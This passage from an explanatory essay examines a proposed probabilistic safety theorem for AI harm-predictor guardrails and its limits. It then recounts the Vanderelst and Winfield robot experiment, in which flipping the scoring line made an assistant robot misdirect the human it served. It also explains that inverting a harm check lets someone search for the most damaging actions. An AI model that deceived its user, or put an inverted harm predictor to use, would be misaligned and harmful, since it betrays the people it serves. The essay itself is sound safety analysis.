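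Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would allow too much added harm even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors are grouped by how closely they match the training target, and R is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

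Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be much larger, as high as 1 per cent if all 10,000 mistakes came from one false belief, such as that constant reassurance is harmless.

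Nobody can currently calculate R or C for a real system, and the theorem assumes that C is finite. The argument that C is small relies on training that never rewards consequences. The safety case also needs the ideal predictor to keep the total risk acceptable, which someone has to check for each use. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. The proposal gives good reasons not to reward a predictor for its effects on the world, but it doesn't stop an assistant from exploiting an honest predictor's errors. The company would still need independent audits and limits on retries.

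### Turning a harm predictor to harmful ends

Someone who controls the check could also use it to find harmful actions instead of blocking them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a woman choosing between two buttons, one with a reward and one with a penalty. The other, her assistant, knew which was which. About once a second, it predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either one.

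The robot scored each predicted outcome by how good it was for the woman. If she headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms to point out the right one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that set the score.

| What the robot maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The woman's outcome | Corrected her when she was wrong |
| Its own outcome | Went to the rewarded button itself |
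| The reverse of the woman's outcome | Misdirected her when she was right |

The experiment was tiny, and the robot's simulation assumed that the woman would always follow its advice. But the principle applies to any check that scores harm, because anyone who can reverse the score can search for the most damaging draft. The added danger depends on what the person could already do. A general language model can predict many consequences without such a check, but a check trained on thousands of real cases of financial ruin might be much more useful to a fraudster.

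Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if they don't match. They doubt this would deter a determined designer or hacker, and they didn't test the idea. A company can make misuse harder by protecting the check's code and giving outsiders a verdict instead of an exact score. Neither measure stops a company from reversing its own check, so Vanderelst and Winfield call for legislation and hold people, not robots, responsible for what robots do.
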